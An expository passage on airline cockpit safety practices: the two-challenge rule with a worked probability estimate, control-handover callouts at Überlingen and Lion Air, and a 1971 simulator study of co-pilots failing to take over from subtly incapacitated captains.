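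Many airlines also use a two-challenge rule. If the pilot flying doesn't respond adequately to two challenges, the other pilot assumes he is incapacitated and takes over. Suppose that among captains who have just let the aircraft drift off course, one in 1,000 is incapacitated, and that a healthy captain fails to answer one call in 20. The probability that the captain is incapacitated is then about 2% after one unanswered call and about 29% after two, which is above the rescuer's original threshold of 17%. This assumes the two silences are independent. A healthy captain absorbed in another problem may well miss both calls, so the true figure could be lower, but taking over from him for a few seconds usually does little harm.

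Pilots announce each transfer of control so that exactly one person is flying at any time. One says "I have control" and the other confirms it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's co-pilot handed over to the captain before leaving his seat, about a minute before the collision. The captain confirmed one second later, and there was no doubt about who should respond when the advisory came. The Lion Air captain also handed over the controls, but the first officer also needed to know how much correction the captain had been making.

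*Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation* (Harper, Kidera and Cullen, 1971) tested whether co-pilots would take over from an incapacitated captain. In a flight simulator, captains secretly pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the approach to landing. In about a quarter of the flights, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the co-pilot didn't take control in time.

The co-pilots had working controls and, unlike the rescuer with her drone, years of training. Subtle incapacity is hard to recognise, because a captain who sits upright with his hands on the controls may seem to have a plan. Some co-pilots may also have hesitated because they were in a simulator, where a captain's odd behaviour could be part of the exercise. The experiment predates most modern crew training, so the proportion may be lower today. A new trial could randomly assign some crews to practise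 the two-challenge rule, then compare how long co-pilots with and without the practice take to say "I have control" after the captain's first missed response.
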